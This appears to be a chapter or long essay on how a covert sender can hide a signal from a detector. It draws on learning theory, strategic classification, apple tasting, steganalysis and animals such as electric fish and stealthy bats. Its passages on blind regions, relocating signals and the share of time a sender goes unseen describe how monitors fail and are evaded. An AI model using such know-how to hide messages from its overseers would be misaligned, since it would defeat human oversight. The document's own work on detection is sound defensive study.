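A sender with a receiver may be unable to move its signal even when these conditions fail. Both may know of many places that nobody watches. But if they have no unused agreement or key, and the defender sees everything else that passes between them, the sender cannot tell the receiver which place to check without also telling the defender.

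## How fast a detector can learn where to look

Suppose a finite number K of locations could carry the sender's signal, where a location is any feature or combination of features. If the defender eventually finds every location the sender uses and never stops watching one it has found, the sender will run out of new locations, even if moving takes little effort. It starts in one location, so it can move at most K − 1 times.

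Either assumption can fail. The retrained networks described two sections back violated the second by forgetting old schemes. The first is harder to satisfy, because a defender doesn't automatically notice a location when a sender uses it. K may also be so large that the sender never runs out of locations in practice.

### Counting mistakes

Learning theorists measure this kind of progress by counting mistakes, so they don't have to specify how long each discovery takes. In online learning, cases arrive one at a time, and the learner classifies each one and is then told whether the classification was right. The learner starts with a list of N candidate rules, one of which is right about every case.

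The learner could follow one rule until it fails, then discard it and go on to the next, making at most N − 1 mistakes. The halving algorithm instead follows the majority of the rules still on the list. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the list, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With 1,000 rules, the worst case is 999 mistakes for the first method and 9 for the second.

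Suppose that activity at each of the K locations is either always innocent or always the sender's. Each way of marking the locations as good or bad is then a candidate rule, so there are 2^K rules, and halving makes at most log₂ 2^K = K mistakes. No learner can guarantee fewer, because knowing the truth about one location gives no information about the others. A defender can do better only if it knows something that links the locations, for instance that the sender can use only three.

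The general version of this number is the Littlestone dimension. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) starts from it. Suppose an adversary wants the learner to be wrong every time and plans its cases as a tree. Each fork is a case, and its two branches are the two possible right answers. The plan works if every path from top to bottom agrees with at least one candidate rule, because the adversary can then call each of the learner's answers wrong and still be consistent with some rule. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that works. Littlestone proved in the 1980s that it equals the lowest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee.

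### When the sender sees the rule first

In that classical account, the cases do not react to the learner. Strategic classification is the study of learning when they do, and its usual examples are loan applicants and students who adjust their records to satisfy a published rule. Ahmadi and colleagues represent the possible adjustments as a manipulation graph, with an arrow from x to x′ if someone whose true features are x can present x′ instead. The learner announces a rule, and each person follows an arrow to features the rule accepts, if there is such an arrow. The learner sees only the features people present.

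In this model, the learner learns more from false alarms than from misses. An innocent person who gets flagged had no arrow to any features the rule would pass, so they stayed put and the learner sees their true features. When the rule passes a sender, the learner sees only the disguise, and the true features could be any that have an arrow to it.

Ahmadi and colleagues therefore change the adversary's tree so that each case has one branch for a false alarm and a separate branch for every disguise in which the learner might miss a sender. The depth of the deepest such tree that works is the strategic Littlestone dimension, and they prove that it equals the lowest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee. The proof assumes that the learner knows the manipulation graph, is told the right answer after every case and makes no random choices. It also assumes that some rule on the list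 classifies everyone correctly, even after they have all moved.

The last assumption, that a perfect rule exists, matters a great deal because it amounts to assuming that the blind region contains nothing useful. Ahmadi and colleagues mention an extreme case in which there are infinitely many possible feature values and anybody can imitate any of them. The strategic Littlestone dimension is then only 1, although earlier bounds were infinite, because a rule that passes anything at all lets everybody through. Each rule therefore passes either everyone or no one, and a single mistake shows which is right. This doesn't help a defender who faces a mixture of senders and innocent people, since no such rule is right about both groups.

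For other graphs, the number of mistakes can depend heavily on how many places a sender can move to. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × Δ once there have been more than d × Δ² cases. Here d is the ordinary Littlestone dimension and Δ is the largest number of alternatives open to any sender. If d is 1 and Δ is 100, a problem that leads to one mistake when nobody moves leads to on the order of 100 mistakes after 10,000 cases. Earlier proofs covered only deterministic learners, and it had been unclear whether randomized learners could do better.

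Random choices do help in shorter contests. Hutton and colleagues give an algorithm that occasionally announces a rule that passes everyone. Senders need no disguise in that round, so the learner sees their true features and can discard every candidate rule that would have been wrong. In all other rounds, it uses a random one of the remaining rules. With N rules and T cases, the expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to √(T log N). The method relies on senders dropping their disguise as soon as they don't need it, which a cautious sender would not do.

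Most of these results also require the learner to know what senders can change. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies learners who don't. Suppose each sender can move only within some distance of its true features, and that distance varies between senders and is unknown to the learner. If the learner sees the true features before choosing a rule, a version of halving still makes only about log N mistakes. If the possible moves follow no such pattern, the number of mistakes can be proportional to N, even for a learner who sees both the true features and the disguise. Up to a constant factor, that is no better than trying one rule after another. When N is about a thousand, knowing that distance limits the senders' moves can therefore reduce the number of mistakes from about a thousand to about ten.

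A partial remedy is to list the manipulation graphs that might be the right one. Ahmadi and colleagues prove a bound on the number of mistakes for this case. The bound grows only logarithmically with the length of the list, but it also grows with the number of moves that the graphs collectively allow, so a defender who tries to cover every conceivable trick may make more mistakes.

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) shows that moves can even make an easy problem impossible to learn. The paper uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can sort into passes and flags in every possible way. A finite number of training examples is enough for learning exactly when the VC dimension is finite. In a simplified version of the paper's construction, each set S of whole numbers has one rule, which passes only a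 few isolated points on a line. The rule for the set {1, 3} passes 1.101 and 3.101, where the digits after the decimal point encode the set. Any one passing point identifies the rule, so the VC dimension is 1.

If everyone can now move by up to a third, a person at 1.333 can reach 1.101 and a person at 3.333 can reach 3.101, but a person at 2.333 can reach nothing that passes. The decimals no longer matter, and with n whole numbers the rules can sort n people in all 2ⁿ ways. In the full construction, n has no upper limit. But the construction depends on rather contrived rules. Filmus and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if both the rules and the possible moves can be described using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, which covers linear rules, decision trees and common neural networks. So for most detectors people actually build, a finite number of labelled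 examples is still enough in principle.

### Signals in combinations

K is small only if each location is a single feature. Suppose a detector records 100 yes-or-no features of every case. A sender can put its signal in the relation between several of them, as in the parity example. The 100 features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 sets of four. A defender who closed one pair a month would need more than 400 years to close all the pairs.

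After catching a signal in one pair of attributes, a sensible defender would compute every other pair from the same data and test them all at once. A whole family of locations then gives the sender no more time than a single location would. The relevant K is the number of families that the defender has to think of separately, which may be quite small. But testing a whole family has other drawbacks.

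### What more features cost

The first problem is chance findings. If a defender tests all 161,700 triples and flags any result that would arise by chance 1% of the time, about 1,617 triples with no signal will be flagged. Each test therefore needs a stricter threshold, and the table shows how strict it must be to keep the risk of even one chance finding at or below 1%. The last column shows how much more material carrying a signal must pass through the detector, on average, to reach that threshold than in a test of one feature chosen in advance. It assumes that test results follow a bell curve when no signal is present.

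| Tests | Number | Chance findings at 1% | Threshold needed | Material needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attributes | 100 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.6 times |
| Pairs | 4,950 | 50 | 1 in 495,000 | 3.9 times |
| Triples | 161,700 | 1,617 | 1 in 16 million | 5.2 times |
| Sets of four | 3,921,225 | 39,212 | 1 in 392 million | 6.3 times |

A detector needs only about six times as much material to run nearly four million tests as to run one, which is a surprisingly small increase. With a fixed amount of material, the signal a sender can hide below the threshold is about two and a half times as strong as it would be against a single test. This is a modest gain for so much additional hiding space.

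The calculation assumes that a single combination carries the whole signal. If the sender spreads the signal thinly over many combinations, no single test will find it, and the detector has to learn how to weigh the features together, which takes far more data. A rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold has a VC dimension one higher than the number of features. In classical theory, which Filmus and colleagues summarise, the number of training examples needed in the worst case is proportional to that dimension. Adding all pairs to the 100 attributes raises the dimension fiftyfold, from 101 to 5,051, and adding all triples as well raises it more than 1,600-fold. The training examples must include labelled cases of the sender's activity, which are usually the scarcest data.

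### One true alarm in a hundred

Labelled cases are scarce partly because senders are rare. Suppose one case in 100,000 involves a sender, and a detector catches 90% of senders with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Its P_E is at most about 0.05, which is close to perfect. But among 100,000 cases it raises on average 0.9 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about one alarm in a hundred is true. For half the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000.

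A second detector can help if it looks at different features. If it has the same error rates and examines only the cases that the first one flags, 0.81 true alarms and 0.1 false ones remain, so 89% of the alarms are true. This assumes that the two detectors' false alarms are independent. In practice, an innocent case that is odd in one way is often odd in others (a new employee may log in at strange hours and also open unfamiliar files), so the real figure would be lower.

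When a signal is in the blind region, checking alarms finds senders no faster than checking cases at random. The detector flags these senders at the same rate as everyone else, so they make up one in 100,000 flagged cases, the same share as among all cases. Investigators would have to check about 100,000 alarms to find one, and the detector would have to screen about 100 million cases to produce that many alarms.

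### When only flagged cases get a label

The mistake bounds are for a learner that is told the right answer after every case. A real defender usually investigates only what it flags, so it gets no examples from the senders it misses. Learning theorists call this apple tasting, after a 1990s toy problem in which an inspector can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) gives spam filtering and the classification of network traffic as practical cases.

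The application determines which mistakes remain hidden. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Apple Tasting* that people seldom check the mail a spam filter sets aside, so the feedback comes from the mail it lets through. Recipients annoyed by spam that gets through can report it, but nobody has reason to report a message hidden in a photograph, so in that case the defender learns only from what it flags.

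A learner who is told every answer can make far fewer mistakes than one who is told answers only about flagged cases. Suppose the sender uses one of infinitely many locations. The first learner can pass everything until its first mistake, which reveals the location. The second would never learn of that mistake, so it must sometimes flag a case without any reason for suspicion. If it does so with probability p over T cases, it raises up to pT false alarms and misses the sender about 1/p times before flagging it. The sum pT + 1/p is smallest when p is 1/√T, and then equals 2√T. Over a million cases, this comes to about 1,000 false alarms and 1,000 misses, compared with a single mistake for the first learner. Raman and colleagues show that no method can improve on the square-root growth.

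If the sender moves among m locations during the contest, the same reasoning gives at most 2√(mT) mistakes, so the limit grows more slowly than the number of locations. Using ten locations over a million cases raises it from 2,000 to about 6,300. If there is a finite number of possible locations, K, the learner can also flag each one the first time it sees activity there, which keeps false alarms below K however long the contest lasts. With four million possible locations, this limit is lower than 2√T only after about four trillion cases.

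In theory, a detector can also learn without random checks. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that if a learner can master a family of rules when it sees the right answer for every case, then a learner that makes no random choices can master the same family when it sees answers only for the cases it flags. In practice, a defender may still prefer random checks because a sender cannot predict them.

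### Other ways to get examples

Defenders can also get labels from outside the detector, because some senders' successes have visible effects. If stolen card numbers turn up in fraudulent purchases, the bank can trace the affected cards back to a shop and look for the intrusion there. The label may arrive months late, but it does not depend on the detector having flagged anything. Outcomes help less against a spy, because the only result may be that someone else has learned a secret.

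An informant, or a captured copy of the sender's program, can reveal a location that no defender had thought of. This is probably the quickest way to close a whole family of locations. However, senders caught this way may not resemble the others, so a detector trained on them may mainly catch careless ones.

Planted test signals give the defender as many labels as it wants. If colleagues hide 200 messages and the detector finds 150, its miss rate for messages of that kind is about 25%, give or take 6 points. If it finds none of 300, its detection rate is very probably below 1%, and the defender knows it needs new features there. Planted signals measure how well the detector covers only the locations the defender has thought of.

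After one discovery, a detector can search stored records with the new features and find many more examples. A steganalyst who learns of the mark that HUGO leaves at a difference of 90 can re-examine every picture on file, including those that HUGO users posted before anyone knew of the mark. A sender that moves its signals elsewhere protects its future ones, but its old ones can still expose it for as long as the records exist.

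This works only if the defender has kept the raw data, and searching old records also produces false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a search of a billion stored emails would raise a million false alarms. An analyst therefore needs a much stricter threshold or some reason to start with particular accounts. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) models this situation. The learner chooses which case to consider next from a fixed collection, but still learns whether it was right only when it flags a case.

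### Anomaly detection with a guarantee

Anomaly detectors avoid the label problem by learning only what is normal, but their users usually cannot tell how many anomalies they miss. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way to guarantee a detection rate for categories that nobody has labelled. Their example is a survey of freshwater insects that may include species missing from the training data. They call specimens of those species aliens.

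The method needs a clean collection without aliens, an unlabelled collection with a known share α of them, and a program that gives each case an anomaly score. The mixed collection consists of normal cases and aliens, so the share of it that scores below any threshold is a weighted average of the shares for the two groups. Write F₀ for the share of normal cases below the threshold, Fₐ for aliens and Fₘ for the mixture. Then

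Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − α)F₀) / α.

Suppose α is 10%, and 95% of the clean cases but only 87% of the mixed ones score below the threshold. Fₐ is then (0.87 − 0.9 × 0.95) / 0.1, or 15%. The threshold therefore catches 85% of the aliens with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the defender can calculate this without having identified any aliens. If 85% is too low, the defender can lower the threshold until Fₐ is small enough.

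The guarantee holds however poor the anomaly scores are, but poor scores lead to more false alarms. If aliens lie in the blind region, their scores have the same distribution as those of normal cases, so the detector must flag 95% of all cases to catch 95% of the aliens. On six standard data sets, false-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, which would be far too high for finding one sender in 100,000.

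Rare aliens also require enormous amounts of data, because the formula divides a small difference by α, their share of the cases. The required number of cases grows roughly as 1/α². For a 95% chance of coming within five percentage points of the target detection rate, this means about 315,000 cases in each collection when α is 10%, 35 million when α is 1% and 35 trillion when α is one in 100,000. Liu and colleagues found the theorem conservative. In one test with 10,000 cases and an α of 1%, guaranteeing the detection rate they observed would have required 6.4 million cases under the theorem. Even a requirement a thousand times smaller would be 35 billion cases when α is one in 100,000.

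The method works with an upper bound on α in place of the exact value, but a loose bound causes more false alarms. Overstating α by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. A valid bound is also hard to find when senders are hiding. A common way to estimate the size of a hidden population is to compare two independent searches. If one detector finds 40 senders, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the first has found 40% of the second's senders, which suggests about 100 senders in all. But senders in the blind region of both detectors cannot appear on either list, so the estimate tends to be too low, and the guarantee fails if α is higher than the defender assumed.

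Liu and colleagues also assume that future aliens will come from the same distribution as those in the mixed collection, and they say this makes the guarantee inappropriate against an adversary. Insects of an unknown species do not change their appearance after the survey begins, but when a sender moves its signal, the estimate of Fₐ goes out of date.

### Innocent data from the wrong source

Even if nothing has changed since training, a detector's model of innocent behaviour may be wrong because the training data came from the wrong population. Steganalysts call this cover-source mismatch. Entrants in the BOSS contest encountered it when some of the 1,000 test pictures turned out to come from a camera not in the training set.

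A small mismatch can cause many false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the innocent pictures given to the detector with the 0.1% false-alarm rate come from an unfamiliar camera, and that it flags 20% of those. Its overall false-alarm rate triples to 0.3%, and only about one alarm in 330 is true. If the defender raises the threshold to compensate, senders using any camera are less likely to be caught. If investigators instead ignore alarms from that camera, senders have a reason to use it.

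The natural remedy is to train on more varied innocent data, and some steganalysts had concluded that this would take millions of pictures. Pasquet, Bringay and Chaumont (2014) tested that conclusion in *Steganalysis with cover-source mismatch and a small learning database*. They used pictures from the website TwitPic and collected the training and test pictures on different dates. They hid messages in the pictures with HUGO and trained an ensemble of 100 simple classifiers, each using 2,000 features picked at random from the 34,671 in a rich model.

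The ensemble classified 81% of the test images correctly after training on 20,000 images and 84% after 50,000, but only 50% after 150,000, which is no better than guessing. A second version let each simple classifier discard features that did more harm than good. Its accuracy was 92% with 20,000 images, then rose to 95% and stayed there. A much simpler method that trained on about seven million images reached 93%. Pasquet and colleagues suspect that the discarded features responded more to differences between sources than to hidden messages.

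The sudden collapse to exactly 50% looks odd, and a fault in the training may have contributed. The detection rates are also much higher than in BOSS, perhaps because most of these pictures had been JPEGs, and JPEG compression leaves less natural noise to hide a signal in. But the second version was also 11 points better at 20,000 images, well before the collapse, so the advantage of dropping features doesn't depend on it.

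This complicates the advice to keep every old feature and add new ones, because a learner with limited data from mixed sources may rely on features that don't help. Pasquet and colleagues also tried sorting the pictures into groups of similar ones and training a separate detector for each group. Accuracy rose from 95.4% to 96.1% with six groups, but only to 95.7% with seven, because each group then had too few training pictures. A defender can keep the old features available without applying all of them to every case.

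### How much of the time the sender goes unseen

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these delays affect the sender. Suppose the defender always takes D days to find and close the sender's current location, and the sender then needs M days to set up its signal somewhere else. The sender operates unseen for D/(D + M) of the time, which is 91% if D is 30 and M is 3, and 9% if those values are swapped.

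Each cycle lasts 33 days in both cases, so a sender with 100 locations takes about nine years to use them up. But the sender is active for 3,000 of those days in the first case and only 300 in the second. Knowing only that K is finite, we can therefore conclude little about how much the sender accomplishes before it runs out of locations.

When a sender relocates quickly, detection has to become much faster to reduce the unseen share substantially. With M at 3 days, cutting D from 30 days to 15 reduces the share only from 91% to 83%. To halve the original 91%, the defender would have to find each location in two and a half days. The defender could also halve it by making relocation harder, which would mean raising M from 3 days to 36 while D stays at 30.

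D is the wait for a first confirmed example plus the time it takes to turn that example into a working detector. If these take 25 days and 5 days, retraining instantly would lower the sender's unseen share from 91% to only 89%, while halving the wait for the first example would lower it to 85%.

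## Animals that signal outside their enemies' senses

A predator that lacks the receptors for a signal cannot grow them in its lifetime. If its prey shifts a signal outside its senses, the predator's species needs many generations to catch up, if it ever does. Biologists have measured both signals and senses in several such cases. Two involve fish that hide their signals from predators. In a third, the predator is the sender, because a hunting bat's calls can warn the moth it is chasing.

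### Electric fish and the catfish that hunt them

Weakly electric fish, which live in fresh water in Africa and in Central and South America, generate faint electric fields to sense objects in the dark and communicate over short distances. Catfish can also sense electric fields, and some eat electric fish. *Predation and Crypsis in the Evolution of Electric Signaling* (Stoddard, Tran and Krahe, 2019) reviews the evidence that such predators have shaped the signals. The catfish's electric receptors respond to slow changes in voltage, up to about 100 hertz (cycles per second), so a pulse with little energy in that range should be hard for them to detect.

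The simplest electric pulse is a single bump of voltage. A slow receptor in effect adds up the voltage over time, so it responds to the area under the bump. In most species the fish adds a second phase of opposite sign, and the two areas largely cancel. If the second phase is an exact upside-down copy of the first and starts τ seconds later, it multiplies the strength of the pulse at a low frequency f by

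2 sin(πfτ).

With a τ of half a millisecond, the second phase removes 84% of the signal at 50 hertz, in the middle of the catfish's range, and doubles it at 1,000 hertz, far above that range. Other electric fish can still sense the pulse because they have a second kind of receptor, tuned to higher frequencies.

In *Predation enhances complexity in the evolution of electric fish signals*, Stoddard (1999) tested this idea with electric eels, which also hunt weakly electric fish and have the same slow receptors. Captive eels attacked electrodes that played the pulses of their prey, and preferred pulses with low-frequency energy. African sharptooth catfish did the same in other laboratory tests. Attempts to repeat the experiment in the wild have failed, probably because the predators are scarce and most species' pulses carry only a metre or so.

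The second phase takes energy to produce, and some energy is wasted because the currents behind the two phases overlap in time and partly cancel. Hiding the low frequencies may also make males less attractive to females. In several genera, breeding males lengthen one phase, which brings the low frequencies back. Hanika and Kramer (2008), in *Plasticity of electric organ discharge waveform in the South African Bulldog fish*, report that a male's pulse grows from 267 to 818 microseconds over his life and lengthens further when he spawns. They think the longer pulse probably helps him mate but exposes him to catfish. Nobody has tested directly whether females prefer the low frequencies.

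Stoddard and colleagues describe fieldwork in Panama that gives some support from wild populations. Fish from streams with more catfish had more tail injuries and pulses with a shorter second phase than fish from other streams in the same drainage. The peak frequency of their pulses also differed by 130 to 320 hertz, but the review is inconsistent about which group's was higher. It is also unclear whether the differences in the pulses are inherited or each fish adjusts its pulse to the danger around it.

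*Brachyhypopomus bennetti* fits this account badly. It is the only member of its genus with a single-phase pulse, according to Saenz, Gu and colleagues (2021) in *Derived loss of signal complexity and plasticity*, yet it lives among electric eels and probably large catfish. In *Two new species and a new subgenus of toothed Brachyhypopomus electric knifefishes*, Sullivan, Zuanon and Cox Fernandes (2013) found regrown tails on more than 60% of their *B. bennetti* specimens and on a similar share of a related species. If a second phase hides a fish well, the related species, which has one, should have been attacked less. But nobody knows how many of the attackers sense electricity, and a count of healed tails leaves out fish eaten whole.

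*B. bennetti* may have a different defence. Its pulse resembles that of the electric eel, whose powerful shock protects it despite its conspicuous signal, so *B. bennetti* may be mimicking an animal that predators avoid. Its single-phase pulse may also help because it keeps its shape when a predator bites off part of the tail.

It is not known whether the catfish have evolved to detect their prey's higher-frequency signals. The anatomy of one South American catfish suggests that they may have, but the only catfish receptors measured in detail belong to North American species that do not hunt electric fish.

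### Going silent

An animal can also avoid detection by not signalling. *Electric stealth through bidirectional signal suppression* (2026), a study led by Lok Poon and William Crampton, recorded electric eels and their prey in an Amazonian stream. According to the University of Central Florida, six loggers collected nearly 107,000 minutes of signals over 27 nights. When an eel came near, some fish fled and others switched off their pulses for several seconds. In the laboratory, the fish reacted far less to eel pulses when the researchers reduced the low frequencies.

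The eel's signal therefore warns its prey, and the eel often stops signalling as it approaches. During these pauses it cannot use its active electric sense, and it probably relies on touch, water movements and any electric fields the prey produces. After it fires a high-voltage burst, which reveals it to the prey, the eel starts signalling again.

Parasitic flies in Hawaii find male crickets by their song, and where the flies are common, many males now have defective wings that leave them permanently silent. These males avoid the flies but can no longer call females. In the terms of the first section, V for the song has fallen to zero.

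### Ultraviolet markings on swordtails

Swordtails are small freshwater fish whose main predator is the Mexican tetra. *A private ultraviolet channel in visual communication* (Cummings, Rosenthal and Ryan, 2003) tested how both species respond to ultraviolet ornaments on male swordtails. The ornaments made males significantly more attractive to females but not to tetras, in both laboratory and field experiments.

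The tetra is less sensitive to ultraviolet than the swordtail but not blind to it, so ultraviolet markings are hard for the predator to see. Across swordtail species, males reflected more ultraviolet where tetras were more numerous. This fits the idea that predators drove the signal into the ultraviolet, and it also suggests that tetras have not become good at seeing it even where they have had the most opportunity. But a correlation across a few related species is weak evidence for either conclusion, and one of the species, *Xiphophorus malinche*, does not use ultraviolet to communicate.

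Ultraviolet signals have a shorter range underwater because particles in the water scatter ultraviolet light more than longer wavelengths. In Susan Milius's Science News article about ultraviolet markings on damselfish, Innes Cuthill of the University of Bristol said that such patterns would be a blur at a distance even to a predator that could see ultraviolet. The short range may help the sender, since a courting female is usually closer than a predator.

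Ultraviolet signals do not give every animal privacy, because a channel is private only if the detectors that matter to the sender cannot sense it. *Hidden Messages* (Stevens and Cuthill, 2007) points out that songbirds' main predators are often birds of prey that can see ultraviolet. Many people had assumed that songbirds' ultraviolet markings were secret because mammals, including humans, mostly cannot see them.

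### Bats that moths hear too late

A bat finds insects by calling and listening for the echo, so it both sends and receives its signal. Many moths can hear the calls in time to escape. A moth can detect a bat from farther away than the bat can detect the moth, because the call only has to reach the moth, while the echo also has to travel back to the bat.

The same difference makes quiet calls useful. If we ignore the sound that air absorbs, the amplitude of a call is inversely proportional to distance on the way out, and the echo from a small target fades in the same way on the return. The moth therefore hears the bat at a distance proportional to the call's amplitude A, while the bat detects the moth at a distance proportional to √A. Suppose a loud bat can detect a moth at 10 metres but the moth hears it at 30. If the bat calls with a tenth of the amplitude, it detects the moth at about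 3.2 metres, slightly farther than the 3 metres at which the moth hears it.

*An aerial-hawking bat uses stealth echolocation to counter moth hearing* (Goerlitz, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2010) reports that the calls of the barbastelle, a European bat, are 10 to 100 times lower in amplitude than those of other bats that catch insects in the air. The team tracked the bats' flight paths, recorded moths' nerve activity, and identified the bats' prey from DNA in their droppings. The moths did not notice the barbastelles until they were close, and the barbastelles mainly caught moths with ears. The team calculated that only bats with such quiet calls hear the moth before the moth can hear them well.

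The barbastelle gives up most of its range (in the example above, it could search only a third as far ahead), but it gains access to prey that louder bats have trouble catching. *How barbastelle bats trick moths* (Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence, 2018) describes later recordings, which showed that the barbastelle calls even more faintly as it closes in on a moth. By then it needs less range, and a call of constant volume would sound increasingly loud to the moth.

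Bats can call quietly for reasons other than stealth. *Calibrated microphone array recordings* explains that bats that pick insects off leaves also call quietly, partly because loud echoes from the vegetation would drown out the prey's faint sounds and echoes. The barbastelle's diet makes stealth a good explanation of what its quiet calls do now, but it cannot show why they first became quiet.

Other bats call at frequencies that most moths hear badly. *Rhinolophus euryale*, a horseshoe bat, calls at around 105 kilohertz, well above the typical limit of moth hearing. *Variability in Echolocation Call Intensity in a Community of Horseshoe Bats* notes that a relative with a similar frequency calls much more loudly and still eats mostly moths, so bats apparently do not need to call quietly at these frequencies.

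High frequencies also reduce range, because air absorbs them more strongly. Above 200 kilohertz the loss is on the order of 10 decibels per metre. At that rate, a sound travelling to a moth 3 metres away and back would lose about 60 decibels to absorption, which leaves a thousandth of its amplitude, and spreading would weaken it further.

### A moth that hears up to 300 kilohertz

The greater wax moth can hear higher frequencies than any bat is known to use. Moir, Jackson and Windmill (2013), in *Extremely high frequency sensitivity in a 'simple' ear*, played sounds of 50 to 300 kilohertz to the moths while they measured the eardrum's vibration with a laser or recorded from the auditory nerve. At 300 kilohertz, the nerves of 15 of 20 moths responded. The highest known frequency in a bat call is 212 kilohertz, and the highest an insect was previously known to hear was 150 kilohertz.

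The moths heard the highest frequencies only when the sound was loud. The average threshold among those that responded was 86.8 decibels at 300 kilohertz and 54.9 at 80 kilohertz, so the sound pressure had to be about 40 times higher at 300 kilohertz. If some bat did call at 300 kilohertz, at 120 decibels measured 10 centimetres from its mouth, a moth with the average threshold would hear it from little more than a metre away. The experiment shows only that the nerves fire, and nobody had tested whether the moths take evasive action.

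Moir and colleagues accept the usual view that bats drove the evolution of moth ears in general, but they doubt that bats explain the top of this range. They consider that bat calls may contain very high frequencies that researchers have missed, since such sounds travel in narrow beams and are hard to record. But they think the sensitivity is more likely a by-product of an ear that responds quickly, because an eardrum that vibrates at many frequencies reacts faster than one tuned to a few. They calculated a response time of about 10 microseconds for the greater wax moth, compared with 20 to 50 for the lesser wax moth and 60 for another group of moths.

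A fast ear may help a moth avoid bats, and it may also help with courtship. Male wax moths attract females with ultrasonic pulses, and the females' eardrums vibrated most at the frequencies of those pulses. Whichever explanation is right, the moth can already hear in a range that bats might otherwise have moved into. James Windmill told Scientific American that it can hear the calls of any bat. He is right about frequency, but the moth may not hear calls that are too quiet. Hearing at 300 kilohertz does not help it detect the barbastelle, whose calls sweep between 28 and 45 kilohertz.

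A moth would need more sensitive ears to hear a barbastelle in time. Holger Goerlitz told National Geographic (2010) that he thought this unlikely to evolve, because the moths would then react to wind and rustling leaves. Each false alarm would take time away from feeding or mating. A sender that hides its signal in natural noise is protected in the same way, because a detector that lowers its alarm threshold to catch the signal also raises more false alarms.

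### Having to match and having to differ

A catfish that hunts by its electric sense needs receptors for the frequencies its prey uses. The prey can avoid being detected this way by using frequencies the catfish can't sense. When a contest like this involves many traits, the side avoiding a match gains an advantage, because it needs to differ in only one trait while its opponent has to match them all.

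Whether additional traits help the detector or the sender depends on how the sender hides. A mimic has to look innocent in every trait the detector measures, so each additional measured trait makes hiding harder. A relocating sender needs only one usable trait that the detector does not measure, so it benefits from having more usable traits. The table gives an example with independent traits. The mimic matches each measured trait with probability 90%, and in the last column the detector measures each usable trait with probability 90%.

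| Number of traits | Mimic matches all of them | Relocating sender has at least one unmeasured trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The cuckoo finch, an African bird, lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and its eggs mimic those of its hosts. Hosts throw out eggs that they recognise as foreign. Each host female lays eggs that look much alike, but their colour and markings differ from those of other females. If background colour, spot size and spot arrangement each came in four equally common forms, a cuckoo finch that chose a nest at random would match the host's eggs one time in four if hosts checked only colour, and one time in 64 if they checked all three traits.

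Here the host is the detector, and extra traits help her, but only if they vary independently. If all blue eggs had small spots, checking the spots on a blue egg would add nothing. The host also benefits from comparing each egg with her own rather than with those of her whole species, because her own eggs vary much less. A security program that compares each employee's behaviour with that employee's past behaviour uses the same idea.

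The last column of the table overstates a relocating sender's advantage in two ways. First, a swordtail gains nothing from a marking that females cannot see, so it probably has a handful of options rather than fifty. Second, the sender must keep the measured traits looking innocent even when the new signal disturbs them. An electric fish can hide its signal at high frequencies only if its pulse adds almost nothing below 100 hertz, which takes energy.

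The detector can also measure more of the traits the sender could use. With ten such traits, raising the chance that the detector measures any given one from 90% to 99% cuts the chance that at least one goes unmeasured from 65% to about 10%. With fifty traits, that chance would still be 39% at the higher measurement rate.

### Escalation and chases among digital animals

A contest may also take a different course when many traits are possible. An arms race is usually pictured as each side exaggerating one trait, as when claws grow stronger and shells grow thicker. Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013) argue in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* that this happens only when there are few options. An animal fleeing a predator can zigzag, hide or stop suddenly, and none of these is a more extreme version of another.

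Wagner and colleagues tested this with Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with random mutations and compete for food. Prey gathered food on a grid of 251 by 251 cells, and predators had to catch prey. Both could evolve to use sensors that covered a wedge up to ten cells ahead. The researchers ran 30 trials with predators and 30 without, each for about 19,500 generations of prey.

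The prey responded partly by escalating. Those that evolved with predators based 9.4% of their actions on sensor data, against 5.0% for those that evolved alone. The prey also explored alternatives. Wagner and colleagues measured this by tracking how often each population's members moved and turned, and adding up the changes over time. The median total was 11,222 steps with predators and 6,399 without. In 27 of the 30 trials with predators, the prey settled into a pattern of frequent movement that prey without predators never reached.

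To test whether the exploration improved the prey's defences, the researchers took predators from the middle of each trial and set them against prey from every stage of it. The attack rate fell steadily and was about a third lower against the last prey than against the first. It fell even during periods when the prey's use of sensor data hardly changed, which suggests that the prey were finding better strategies of similar complexity. Their final rates of movement were below the highest they had tried, so they did not simply move more and more.

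The steady fall differs from the cycles in the section on alternating training, where a detector forgot old schemes and the sender went back to them. However, the prey were tested against predators from only one point in each trial, so they may have lost defences against earlier predators. The predators improved too, catching more of the mid-trial prey as the trials went on. The sensors' range and the kinds of object they could report were fixed, so the prey could not evolve a signal outside them. They could only behave differently within range or move out of it. The experiment is therefore evidence about evasion when prey have many options, but not about what happens when a detector gains a new sense.

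### Detectors that nobody designs

The animal cases probably make relocating a signal look safer than it is against human defenders. Once steganalysts found the mark that HUGO left in pictures, they could add four features and use them immediately. Catfish receptors change only through mutations, which arise without any analysis of the prey's signal and have to be useful enough to spread through the population.

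Predators may also gain little from evolving to detect signals outside their senses. Goerlitz noted in a University of Bristol press release that a predator that fails loses only its dinner, while the prey loses its life, which is why he called the barbastelle's success rare. A catfish that can eat other fish may lose so little by missing the electric ones that better receptors never spread. A bank has a stronger reason to improve a detector that misses fraud.

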